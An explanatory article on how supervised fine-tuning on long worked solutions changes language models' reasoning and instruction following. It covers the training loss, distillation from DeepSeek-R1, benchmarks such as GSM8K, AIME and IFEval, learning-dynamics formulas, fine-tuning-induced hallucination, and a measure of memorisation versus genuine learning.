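# Fine-tuning language models on reasoning tasks: how reasoning and instruction following change during training

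## What reasoning fine-tuning is and how its effects are scored

Reasoning fine-tuning trains an existing large language model on problems paired with worked solutions until it writes solutions of the same kind. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which covers any further training that raises the probability a model gives to supplied answers. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because a program can check the final answer. The training also affects abilities well beyond those subjects. For example, a model that has learned to solve competition maths may also improve at science questions, or get worse at keeping to a word limit.

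### The training objective

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

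SFT works on the same probabilities. Each training example has a prompt *x* and a response *y*. At every position in the response, the model sees the prompt and the supplied tokens up to that point, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the loss for one example as a sum, which they then average over the training set:

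$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the supplied response has three tokens: "36", "sodas" and the end marker. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their sum, 1.02. The loss also equals −log 0.36, where 0.36 is the product of the three probabilities and the chance that the model would write exactly this response. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.51.

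Developers mask the prompt, so the model reads the question but the loss excludes its predictions of the question's words. They also choose which parts of the rest of the conversation count toward the loss. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a coding model trained from the same checkpoint and data mix. For the version that answers directly, the developers removed the reasoning and computed the loss on every assistant turn. For the version that reasons first, they computed it only on the last turn, including its reasoning. Two models "trained on the same data" can therefore have quite different training targets.

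In reasoning fine-tuning, the response is a chain of thought (the intermediate steps) followed by the final answer. The loss is a sum that gives every token the same weight, so if the steps take 6,000 tokens and the answer takes five, more than 99.9 per cent of the terms come from the steps. The model is therefore mostly learning how to write a solution, and no term in the loss measures whether a solution it writes on its own would be right.

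### From short human solutions to long distilled ones

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for later work in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. At OpenAI, they paid people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions of two to eight steps, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on it. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when fine-tuned to write out its working, but only 5.2 per cent when fine-tuned to give the answer alone. By a naive extrapolation, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, tens of thousands of times more than the largest GPT-3, to solve 80 per cent.

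That estimate proved wrong, largely because the solutions used for training changed. Researchers first found that a suitable prompt could get a large model to write a chain of thought without any further training. Yu and colleagues describe SFT on such chains as the next step, which builds the behavior into the model's weights. Models then took over writing the training data. For *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote both the problems and their solutions, with the solutions written as Python programs. Fine-tuning on them raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6 to 68.2 per cent on GSM8K, and adding a second model to choose among its candidate answers raised the score above 80 per cent. Training a smaller model (the student) to imitate text written by a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation.

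The solutions became far longer in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek had first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning (RL) alone: the model attempted problems, a program scored the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. Over the run, its responses grew longer and increasingly included checking and changes of approach. Such a long chain of thought reads quite unlike a textbook solution. In one of DeepSeek's training examples, the derivation of a formula is followed by "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", then a review of the derivation, the answer, and a check of the answer by substitution. The maths responses in DeepSeek's fine-tuning set average 6,094 tokens, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had capped theirs at 400.

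DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, without using reinforcement learning (RL). The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, a hard maths competition, while the same base model scored only 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of RL. For small models, training on a stronger model's outputs clearly worked better than RL, and much of the later research on reasoning fine-tuning uses this method. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical dataset, built from 20,480 maths problems. A larger model wrote several solutions to each problem, up to 16,384 tokens long, and the researchers kept only solutions whose final answer a checking program accepted.

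### Kinds of model, and the place of SFT

This research involves three kinds of model. A base model has been pretrained on a huge body of text and can continue a passage, but has not been trained to follow requests. An instruct model has had that training and usually answers without a long chain of thought. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering. One set of weights can fit more than one of these labels. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has one mode without the long reasoning and two with it.

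Large laboratories now usually run SFT before RL. R1-Zero had shown that RL could produce strong reasoning without SFT, but the model's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand readable long chains of thought, applied RL, ran a second and much larger round of SFT, and finished with more RL. The second round of SFT started again from the base model, so the gains from the first round of RL reached the final model only through text that the RL-trained model had written.

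Alibaba's Qwen3 is also trained by imitation and then reinforcement, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. By September 2026, DeepSeek was calling SFT followed by RL and then on-policy distillation the "standard paradigm" (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the text itself and learns from the probabilities that its teachers assign to each token. SFT may therefore be the first of several stages or, for a small distilled model, all of the reasoning training. Results from the second case may not carry over to the first, where later stages can repair damage from SFT.

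### Tests of reasoning

The loss is a poor guide to whether a model can solve problems. Cobbe and colleagues trained one model for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Its loss on the test solutions soon began to worsen, but the share of test problems it solved kept rising. Researchers therefore score a model by checking its answers to problems it has not seen.

GSM8K, with about 1,000 problems held back for testing, is the easiest of the common tests. MATH contains competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and most researchers use a subset of 500. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students, with 15 questions per paper that each have a number as the answer. GPQA contains doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems and is scored by running the model's code against test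 cases. For a model fine-tuned on maths, the first three tests are in-domain. Gains on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, which are out-of-domain, are better evidence that something more general than maths has improved.

The usual score is the average accuracy of single attempts. Ren and colleagues sample three answers per question on most reasoning tests and ten on the AIME, which has only 30 questions a year across two papers, so each is worth more than three percentage points. An answer counts as correct if it matches the key, but the key can be wrong. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, six people at a party share 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The official solution adds an unexplained 3 to the number drunk and gives 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2 per cent of the problems contain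 errors of this kind, which matter more when a model's accuracy is 97 per cent than when it is 20.

The best current models score close to the maximum on several of these tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks top scores from 2020 to 2025 and finds that they passed 90 per cent on one benchmark after another. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MATH-500 scores. Fine-tuning research mostly uses much smaller open models, whose scores still differ widely on the harder tests. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models range from 28.9 to 72.6 per cent on the AIME but only from 83.9 to 94.3 per cent on MATH-500, so a small difference on MATH-500 deserves little weight.

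### Tests of instruction following

Instruction following is harder to score, since people disagree about whether a reply has "a funny tone". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only instructions that a short program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of constraint, such as a minimum word count, a reply entirely in a given language, no commas, output entirely in JSON (a structured data format), or an exact closing phrase.

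IFEval produces four scores, and papers do not all report the same one. The prompt-level score counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets every constraint in it, while the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately. A response that meets two constraints out of three scores zero on the first measure and two-thirds on the second. Each measure also has a strict and a loose version. The loose version removes bold formatting or an opening line such as "Sure, here it is" and checks the response again, so that these do not cause a failure, but removing a line can also bring an overlong response under its word limit. On the same responses, GPT-4's strict scores were 76.9 per cent at prompt level and 83.6 per cent at instruction level. DeepSeek reports the first of these measures and Ren and colleagues report the second, so their figures are not directly comparable.

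IFEval does not measure whether a reply is true. For example, one of its prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words, and a reply that names the wrong person would still pass if it stayed under the limit.

### Correct answers and compliant answers

One problem can test both reasoning and instruction following. In a lightly reworded problem from GSM8K, a kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds and 2 Bulldogs. Each Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each Bulldog eats 3, and the model must work out how much food they need for a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs 6, which makes 21 a day and 147 a week. The prompt can also include a constraint from IFEval that the response use no commas.

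| Response | Correct? | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|
| The Shepherds eat 15 kg a day and the Bulldogs eat 6 kg. That makes 147 kg a week. | Yes | Yes |
| The Shepherds eat 15 kg a day, the Bulldogs eat 6 kg, and the total for the week is 147 kg. | Yes | No |
| The Shepherds need 35 kg a week and the Bulldogs need 14 kg. That makes 49 kg. | No | Yes |

OpenAI's fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model actually made the mistake in the last row. It reached 49 because it left out that there were three Shepherds and multiplied the number of Bulldogs, instead of their food, by seven. One program checks whether the final number is 147, another checks for commas, and neither result affects the other. Most studies measure reasoning and instruction following on separate sets of prompts, though a later benchmark, MathIF, scores both on the same maths answers.

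The four DeepSeek models in the next table all started from the same pretrained network, so they show how much reasoning and instruction following can diverge. The scores are percentages, and IFEval is reported as strict prompt-level accuracy.

| Model | Kind | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Base | not reported | 58.6 |
| V3 | Instruct | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| R1-Zero | Reasoning, RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
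| R1 | Reasoning, SFT and RL | 79.8 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero solves twice as many AIME problems as the instruct model but follows instructions less reliably than the base model. R1 keeps the gain in maths and follows instructions nearly as well as the instruct model. The intermediate checkpoints give some idea of how. In R1's first round of RL, which concentrated on reasoning, the AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0, while the IFEval score for instruction following only rose from 71.7 to 72.0. The checkpoint from the second round of SFT, which included general-purpose data, scored 78.1 on IFEval, and the last round of RL, which also rewarded helpfulness, raised that to 83.3. One model can evidently be good at both reasoning and following instructions, at least if it is very large and has had long, expensive training.

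The effects of SFT alone are less clear. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same long maths solutions. Qwen3-14B improved in both maths, from 77.8 to 95.1 per cent on MATH-500, and instruction following, from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval. InternLM2.5-20B gained more in maths, from 53.7 to 80.3, but its IFEval score fell from 51.1 to 46.9. What does reasoning fine-tuning reliably improve, and what does it put at risk? In what order do the gains and losses appear during training? Are the losses unavoidable if reasoning is to improve, or do they come from choices about data and training that developers could make differently?

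## How training on one example changes answers to others

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes one worked solution more likely therefore changes the answers to other questions too, sometimes questions far from the training data. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for this side effect. It gives the change in the model's log-probabilities on one prompt, *o* (observed), after a single step of training on another, *u* (used for the update):

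$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx -\eta \, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

The learning rate η sets the step size. The other factors are easiest to read from right to left, because the effect starts as an error on the trained prompt and ends as a change in probability on the observed prompt.

### The three factors

A language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. G(u) is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target, calculated by subtracting a vector that has 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. If the model gives the target token a probability of 0.2, the gap for that token is −0.8, which the minus sign in the formula turns into an upward push. If the probability is already 0.99, the gap is only −0.01, so the push is very small.

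K(o,u) determines how much of the push reaches the other prompt. Writing *z* for the logits and θ for the weights, it is

$$K(o,u) = \nabla_\theta z(o)\, \nabla_\theta z(u)^{\top}$$

Each gradient measures how the logits on that prompt would change if each weight changed slightly. K, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, is large when the logits on both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero when they do not.

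A(o) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's logit change. A token's log-probability rises only if its logit change is above that average, so changing every logit by the same amount has no effect.

The derivation uses a first-order Taylor approximation, in which a small change in the weights changes the log-probability by roughly its gradient times the weight change. The weight change is −η times the gradient of the loss on *u*. The chain rule splits both gradients at the logits, which gives A, K and G.

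### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is the target. The gap is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A unit step on the logits changes them by −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, which multiplies the probabilities by 0.50, 2.23 and 0.90. Once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the target is the most likely token.

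A second prompt starts from the same probabilities and has a similarity of 0.5 to the first, so its logits move half as far.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 (target) | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prompts before the update | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trained prompt after it | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second prompt after it | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The model's probability for token 2 on the second prompt has risen from 0.20 to 0.34, although it was not trained on that prompt. The arithmetic is the same whether or not token 2 is the right answer there. The model has generalised if it is, but if token 1 is right, the update has made the model's answer to the second prompt worse.

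A doctoral thesis by Ren (2025), *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows this effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one step of training on an image of a 4, the network assigned a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9 but barely changed its prediction for a 0.

### Probe answers during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland then tested the account on language models. They fine-tuned two families of small models, Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion), on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each prompt in these datasets has a preferred and a rejected response, and they trained on the preferred one.

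No one can track every response a model might write, so the researchers tracked 14 kinds of response to each of 500 training prompts. One prompt asks how to cheat in poker, and the preferred response is "What do you mean by cheating?" For a prompt like this, the tracked responses include a paraphrase of the preferred response, the same words in random order, and an unrelated sentence about a purple cat.

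| Probe response | Log-probability during training |
|---|---|
| The trained response | Rises throughout |
| A paraphrase of it | Rises, then falls |
| The rejected response | Rises, then falls |
| A preferred response from the test set | Rises, then falls |
| An unrelated sentence from ChatGPT | Rises, then falls, usually sooner |
| The trained response to a different prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
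| The trained response with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |

Ren explains these curves by two opposing effects. Training raises the probability of similar responses through K, but it also pushes down the probability of every response other than the target, because the probabilities must sum to one. Shuffled text is too dissimilar to get much of the increase, so its probability falls from the start. The probability of a paraphrase rises at first, then falls once the model has mostly learned the target and the gap has shrunk.

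This last step is less rigorous than the formula. Both forces come from the gap, so a smaller gap should weaken both. A plausible added assumption is that the model first learns what the target and the paraphrase have in common. The remaining gap would then be in the exact wording, where the two compete.

### Borrowed phrases

Most surprisingly, the probability of a response trained for a different prompt keeps rising, even though it makes no sense as an answer to the observed prompt. Preferred responses from the test set are the same sort of text, but the model never trains on them, and their probability eventually falls. The continued rise therefore seems to come from training on the response with its own prompt, with part of the effect carrying over to the observed prompt through K.

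Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause a kind of hallucination in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts from its training answer to question B. The risk should be greatest when the two questions are similar. In Ren's illustration, a model asked for Python code imports a function called "fscore" from a library that has no such function. The name may come from forum posts that discuss the F1 score informally.

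They call the explanation hypothetical, and their experiment does not establish it. They measured the probability the models assigned to whole responses supplied by the researchers, and did not count false statements in text the models wrote. Even if a response becomes a billion times more likely, it can still be too unlikely ever to appear in that text.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts about which country a place is in, then measured its accuracy on real facts that it had known before training and that were not in the training data. Some of the invented places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented facts, accuracy on the real facts fell by 39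 percentage points for the name-like places and by at most 4 for the identifiers.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the invented names with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
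|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is good evidence that similarity determines which other answers an update disturbs, since the task and the training signal were the same throughout. Kaplan and colleagues derive a one-step formula that multiplies the error on the new fact by the overlap between the representations of the two places. It closely resembles Ren and Sutherland's formula, where K for a model's final layer of weights is the overlap between the two internal representations, applied equally to every token. Kaplan and colleagues correctly predict the order of the losses with their formula, but they don't use it to predict their size.

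### What this predicts for reasoning data

Ren and Sutherland's SFT experiments used ordinary assistant dialogues, so applying their results to long worked solutions is partly inference. The formula suggests that the features these solutions share will spread furthest. Suppose ten training examples each have a similarity of 0.05 to an unrelated prompt. If all ten push toward the same token with the same force, together they shift the model's prediction for that prompt as much as one example with a similarity of 0.5, which moved it from 0.20 to 0.34 in the example above. If they push toward ten different tokens, most of the effect cancels out. The numbers in maths solutions differ from problem to problem, but the headings, the boxed final answer and phrases such as "Wait, let me check" recur in thousands of them.

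A distilled dataset may strengthen this effect, because one teacher model usually writes all of it. Ren and Sutherland noticed that two texts by the same language model can have a high K even when their subjects are unrelated. The context for each prediction also includes the response so far, so the contexts for a chemistry question and a geometry problem become much more similar after a thousand tokens of reasoning in the same style.

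Shared habits should also spread early, because the model soon learns to predict a stock phrase, after which the phrase contributes little to the gap. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) found that models in general fine-tuning picked up topic and style quickly but facts slowly. Kaplan and colleagues saw a similar order in their model's internal representations. During the first epoch, its representations of the real places shifted by about 5 per cent whichever kind of name it was learning, which they attribute to the question-and-answer format. After that, the shift grew only when the model was learning the name-like facts, reaching about 11 per cent.

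Evidence suggests that traces of fine-tuning appear even when a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference revealed the format and general content of the training data, even when the models were processing random text.

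Developers want some of this spread, since checking one's work is useful in chemistry as well as in maths. But a habit learned in training can also conflict with an instruction. If thousands of training solutions put a comma after "First" or "So", a model fine-tuned on them will tend to add those commas even when a user has asked for none.

### Pushing answers down

Unlike SFT, some methods also lower the probability of bad answers, which can cause what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. In the three-token example, if training lowers the third token's probability from 0.1 instead of raising the second's, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The most likely token gains all the probability the others lose, and the second token becomes less likely even though training never penalised it. Ren and Sutherland studied the effect in direct preference optimisation, which trains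 on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *SPS* (2026) extends the idea to RL for reasoning and suggests it may be why models stop exploring alternative solutions.

Ren's thesis applies the analysis to individual tokens in maths solutions. In one example, a model has to count the odd primes below 30. It lists the primes correctly, but omits 29 when it selects the odd ones and answers 8 instead of 9. RL penalises the whole solution, including the correct steps, and the penalty carries over to the same steps in correct solutions.

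Ren used similarity between tokens to predict which problems this effect would harm most. On 100 AIME questions, the ten problems with the highest predicted harm included five or six of the ten most harmed, compared with about two for a random ranking. This is a fairly demanding test because Ren made the predictions before training and on real reasoning problems.

The practical benefit is less certain. Softening the penalty on the flagged tokens raised the average score on five maths benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five training set-ups. Most of the 0.8-point gain came from one extra correct answer on the AIME.

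### Limits of the formula

The formula is a linear approximation, accurate only for small steps. In the three-token example, it predicts that the target's log-probability will rise by 1.14, but the true rise is 0.92. With a step a hundred times smaller, the predicted and true rises are both 0.0114. Real learning rates are small enough for the approximation to work for a single update, but the errors can build up over thousands of updates. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far a fine-tuned model can drift from its linear approximation, provided that the fine-tuned model stays close to the pretrained one. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent on one example. Most fine-tuning uses batches and optimisers such as Adam, which carry momentum over from earlier steps, and Ren leaves momentum to future work.

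Explaining a whole training run also requires assuming that K stays fairly stable. Ren needs only a weak form of this assumption, that if training on one example affects prompt A more than prompt B early on, it still does so later. In the digit classifier, this held after roughly the first 30 of 1,000 epochs, even though the overall size of K changed a great deal. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where K changed during fine-tuning but kept much the same direction. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) tracked stand-ins for the three factors while training a model on images and text. The effect of each step stayed fairly steady, and the main change was that the model's predictions became more confident.

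Much other work assumes that relative influence is stable. *LARK* (2026) assumes this in the theory behind its method for choosing which solutions to distil. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selects reasoning data by gradient similarity, with a guarantee that holds only while the weights stay near their starting point. *TraPO* (2025) assumes stability and also that similar questions have aligned gradients. A study of jigsaw puzzles, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), calls stable relative influence "a reasonable hypothesis". These papers add little evidence that the assumption is true. Ren is less confident in the analysis when training substantially changes a model's internal representations, as a long run on thousands of distilled solutions might.

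Long solutions create a problem of their own. The change at each token of an observed answer is a sum over every token of the trained one:

$$\Delta_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m\, K_{m,l}\, G_l$$

Two solutions of 6,094 tokens, the average length in DeepSeek's maths data, have about 37 million pairs of positions, each with its own K. Each K is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so it can redirect a push from one token to another. Ren mostly reduces K to a single number for its size, which discards the information about this redirection. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids the complexity by analysing only the first token of a response. That is reasonable for studying needless refusals, because the first token largely settles whether a model refuses, but the first token of a maths solution is almost no help in predicting whether the answer will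 be right.

The formula also describes predictions on a supplied text. When a model writes its own solution, a small change in probability near the start can lead to a completely different derivation. A model can also give a correct solution a higher probability without getting better at reasoning, which Ren lists among the main limitations of the analysis.

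## Memorising a solution and learning to solve the problem

Training loss falls both when a model gets better at solving problems and when it memorises the supplied solutions, so the two can look the same by the end of a run. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, fine-tuned copies of one model on the same maths problems at different learning rates. Several copies eventually answered nearly every training problem correctly, but their scores on new problems differed widely.

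Reasoning tasks make it possible to distinguish memorising a solution from learning to solve the problem, because each problem has one correct answer but many correct solutions. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The supplied solution divides 48 by 2 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. A model that reproduces this solution word for word may have worked the answer out or may be reciting it. If the model opens with "In May, Natalia sold half as many clips as in April" and still reaches 72, it has not simply copied the supplied solution.

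A perfect copy is therefore weak evidence of learning, so Kang and colleagues examined the model's answers from before it could copy the supplied solution. On some training problems, it gave wrong answers until it began reproducing that solution. On others, it first reached the right answer in its own words and only later reproduced the supplied text. The learning rate strongly affected how many problems fell into each group.

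### Pre-memorization train accuracy

Kang and colleagues turned this observation into a measure, which they call pre-memorization train accuracy. It needs two numbers for every training problem at every epoch. The first is accuracy, the share of the model's sampled solutions that end in the right answer. The second is the perplexity of the supplied solution *y*, which has *n* tokens:

$$\text{Perp}_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log f_m(y \mid x)\right)$$

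Here *f_m(y | x)* is the probability that the model after epoch *m* gives to the whole solution. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gives every token in the solution a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1. A three-token response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.4, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

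An example counts as memorised when its perplexity falls below a threshold, *p*. (One sentence in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the formulas that follow it are correct.) Masked accuracy is ordinary accuracy, set to zero once the example counts as memorised:

$$\text{MaskedAcc}_m = \text{Acc}_m \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Perp}_m > p]$$

The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The final score takes the best masked accuracy so far and caps it at the current accuracy:

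$$\text{PreMemAcc}_m = \min\left\{\max_{1 \le m' \le m} \text{MaskedAcc}_{m'},\ \text{Acc}_m\right\}$$

The cap covers the uncommon case where a model loses the ability to solve a training problem it once solved.

Suppose *p* is 1.1 and two training problems, A and B, have the same perplexities over three epochs.

| Epoch | Perplexity | Accuracy on A | Masked | Accuracy on B | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
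| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

After the third epoch the model answers both problems correctly every time. Problem A scores 0.6, the smaller of 0.6 and 1.0, because the model could often solve it before memorising the solution. Problem B scores 0. If these were the only training problems, the average would be 0.3, and Kang and colleagues would expect the model to solve about 30 per cent of new problems of the same kind.

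The result depends on how often someone checks. With no checkpoint at epoch 2, problem A would score 0.2 instead of 0.6.

### Predicting scores on new problems

Kang and colleagues tested the measure on 52 training runs, in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K or MATH. They varied the peak learning rate over a thousandfold range and trained for one, three or six epochs on the full data. In a few runs they used half or a quarter of the data and repeated it more often, to match the number of updates in three epochs on the full set.

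For each model and dataset pair, they calculated R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that the measure accounts for. A perfect predictor would have an R² of 1.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

These values are high, but each run supplies several checkpoints, so the points are not independent. The two quantities were also nearly equal, which is a stronger result than a correlation, probably because a training problem works almost like a test problem until the model has memorised its solution. Less obviously, the early score still predicts test accuracy several epochs later, when the model can reproduce most of the training set.

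The researchers also compared the measure with three older predictors of the gap between training and test accuracy. The new measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap, compared with −0.72 for how much the gradient varies between batches, 0.59 for how far the weights have moved, and −0.04 for an estimate based on the model's confidence. The comparison is a little unfair to the confidence estimate, because its inventors designed it for unlabelled problems held out of training. Kang and colleagues applied it to the training problems, where a model that has memorised the solutions will be confident about nearly everything.

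### Changing the first words of the solution

An average over the training set doesn't show which solutions a model has only memorised. To find out, Kang and colleagues added "First" or "We know that" after the training question, so that the model had to continue from words that the supplied solution does not contain. Either phrase could begin a good solution. A model that has learned how to find Natalia's total should still get to 72 from "First", whereas one that has only memorised the text may not.

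They ran this test on two models, one fine-tuned on GSM8K and the other on MATH, each for six epochs. Both models answered the original training questions almost perfectly but did much worse with the added words. The drop was far larger on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy.

So the measure does identify fragile answers, but this doesn't show that memorising made them fragile. Problems with low scores are the ones the model found hard in the first place, and a model's answers to hard problems may be more fragile however it learned the solutions.

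### Choosing which problems to add

Kang and colleagues also used the fragile problems to create more training data. They trained a model, picked out the problems with a pre-memorization accuracy below 0.75, and had a GPT model rephrase them. They added the rephrased problems to the training set, retrained, and repeated the process for five rounds.

On GSM8K, this method reached the same test accuracy with half as many examples as adding rephrased problems at random. On the three easier levels of MATH, with a different model (DeepSeekMath 7B), random selection needed 1.5 times as many examples as the method. The method also beat two other ways of favouring hard problems. One judged difficulty by the number of lines in a GSM8K solution or the level that MATH assigns to a problem. The other compared the perplexity of a solution with and without its question.

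This saves examples but not computing, because each round requires a new training run and fresh samples for the whole original training set. It is worthwhile if people write the new problems, since their time is expensive, but less so if a model can write thousands of them cheaply.

### How much depends on the threshold

Kang and colleagues tried a range of values for *p* and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. With *p* at 1, practically nothing counts as memorised and the score is just training accuracy. As *p* rises, the score falls, eventually to zero. For any single checkpoint that does better on training problems than on test problems, some value of *p* will therefore give roughly the right test accuracy. The result is significant because one value works for many different runs.

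Two checks with Llama 3 8B and GSM8K make it unlikely that the high R² comes from overfitting the threshold *p*. A threshold fitted on one to three runs also predicted the results of other runs, and one fitted on half of the test problems worked on the other half. But the best threshold changes with the model and the dataset, and finding it requires a scored test set and some runs that differ in test accuracy and involve memorisation. Anyone who has these can calculate test accuracy directly, so the measure is probably more useful for examining individual problems than for replacing a test.

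Low perplexity is also weak evidence of copying when the solution is short. There are few sensible ways to write out halving 48 and adding the result to 48, so a capable model might assign the supplied one a high probability without having memorised it.

High perplexity can also mislead, because a model can memorise a technique and still write each solution in different words from the training solution. Such a model would have high pre-memorization accuracy and score well on ordinary test problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) reports results on altered versions of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. Every model tested did worse when the changes were substantial, and many of the errors came from applying a familiar technique without checking that it still suited the problem.

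Kang and colleagues could not have detected this, because their training and test problems came from the same distribution. Their results show that the measure predicts accuracy on more problems of the same kind. The conference version's title, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (2025), is suitably narrower than the original title.

### Later tests on short solutions

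Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote the closest follow-up, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*. They reused the test with added opening words but did not calculate pre-memorization accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems with fairly short solutions, and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. The two had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, but the later one gave the reference solutions a far higher perplexity, which means it assigned much lower probability to solutions other than its own.

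| | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K with added opening words | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Average of six other test sets | 60.2 | 58.1 |

The added words lowered the later checkpoint's score by 4.0 points and the earlier one's by 1.5. Ruan and colleagues used test problems, so neither checkpoint had memorised the solutions, which suggests a more general rigidity. The later checkpoint also gained less from repeated attempts, and with three or more samples per problem it was less likely than the earlier one to get at least one right.

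The differences are small, though, and come from only one pair of checkpoints. Two of the other test sets accounted for most of the loss on those sets, and the later checkpoint did better on another. Ruan and colleagues also report that accuracy on GPQA held steady while perplexity rose from about 5 to 41. But that accuracy was about 25 per cent, the same as guessing on questions with four options, so it is poor evidence that reasoning survived.

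Memorising and learning can also happen together. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), models trained on logic puzzles kept improving on new puzzles as they memorised more of the training puzzles. Kang and colleagues' results fit this, since a model could memorise nearly all of its training data and still do well on the test if it had first learned to solve the problems.

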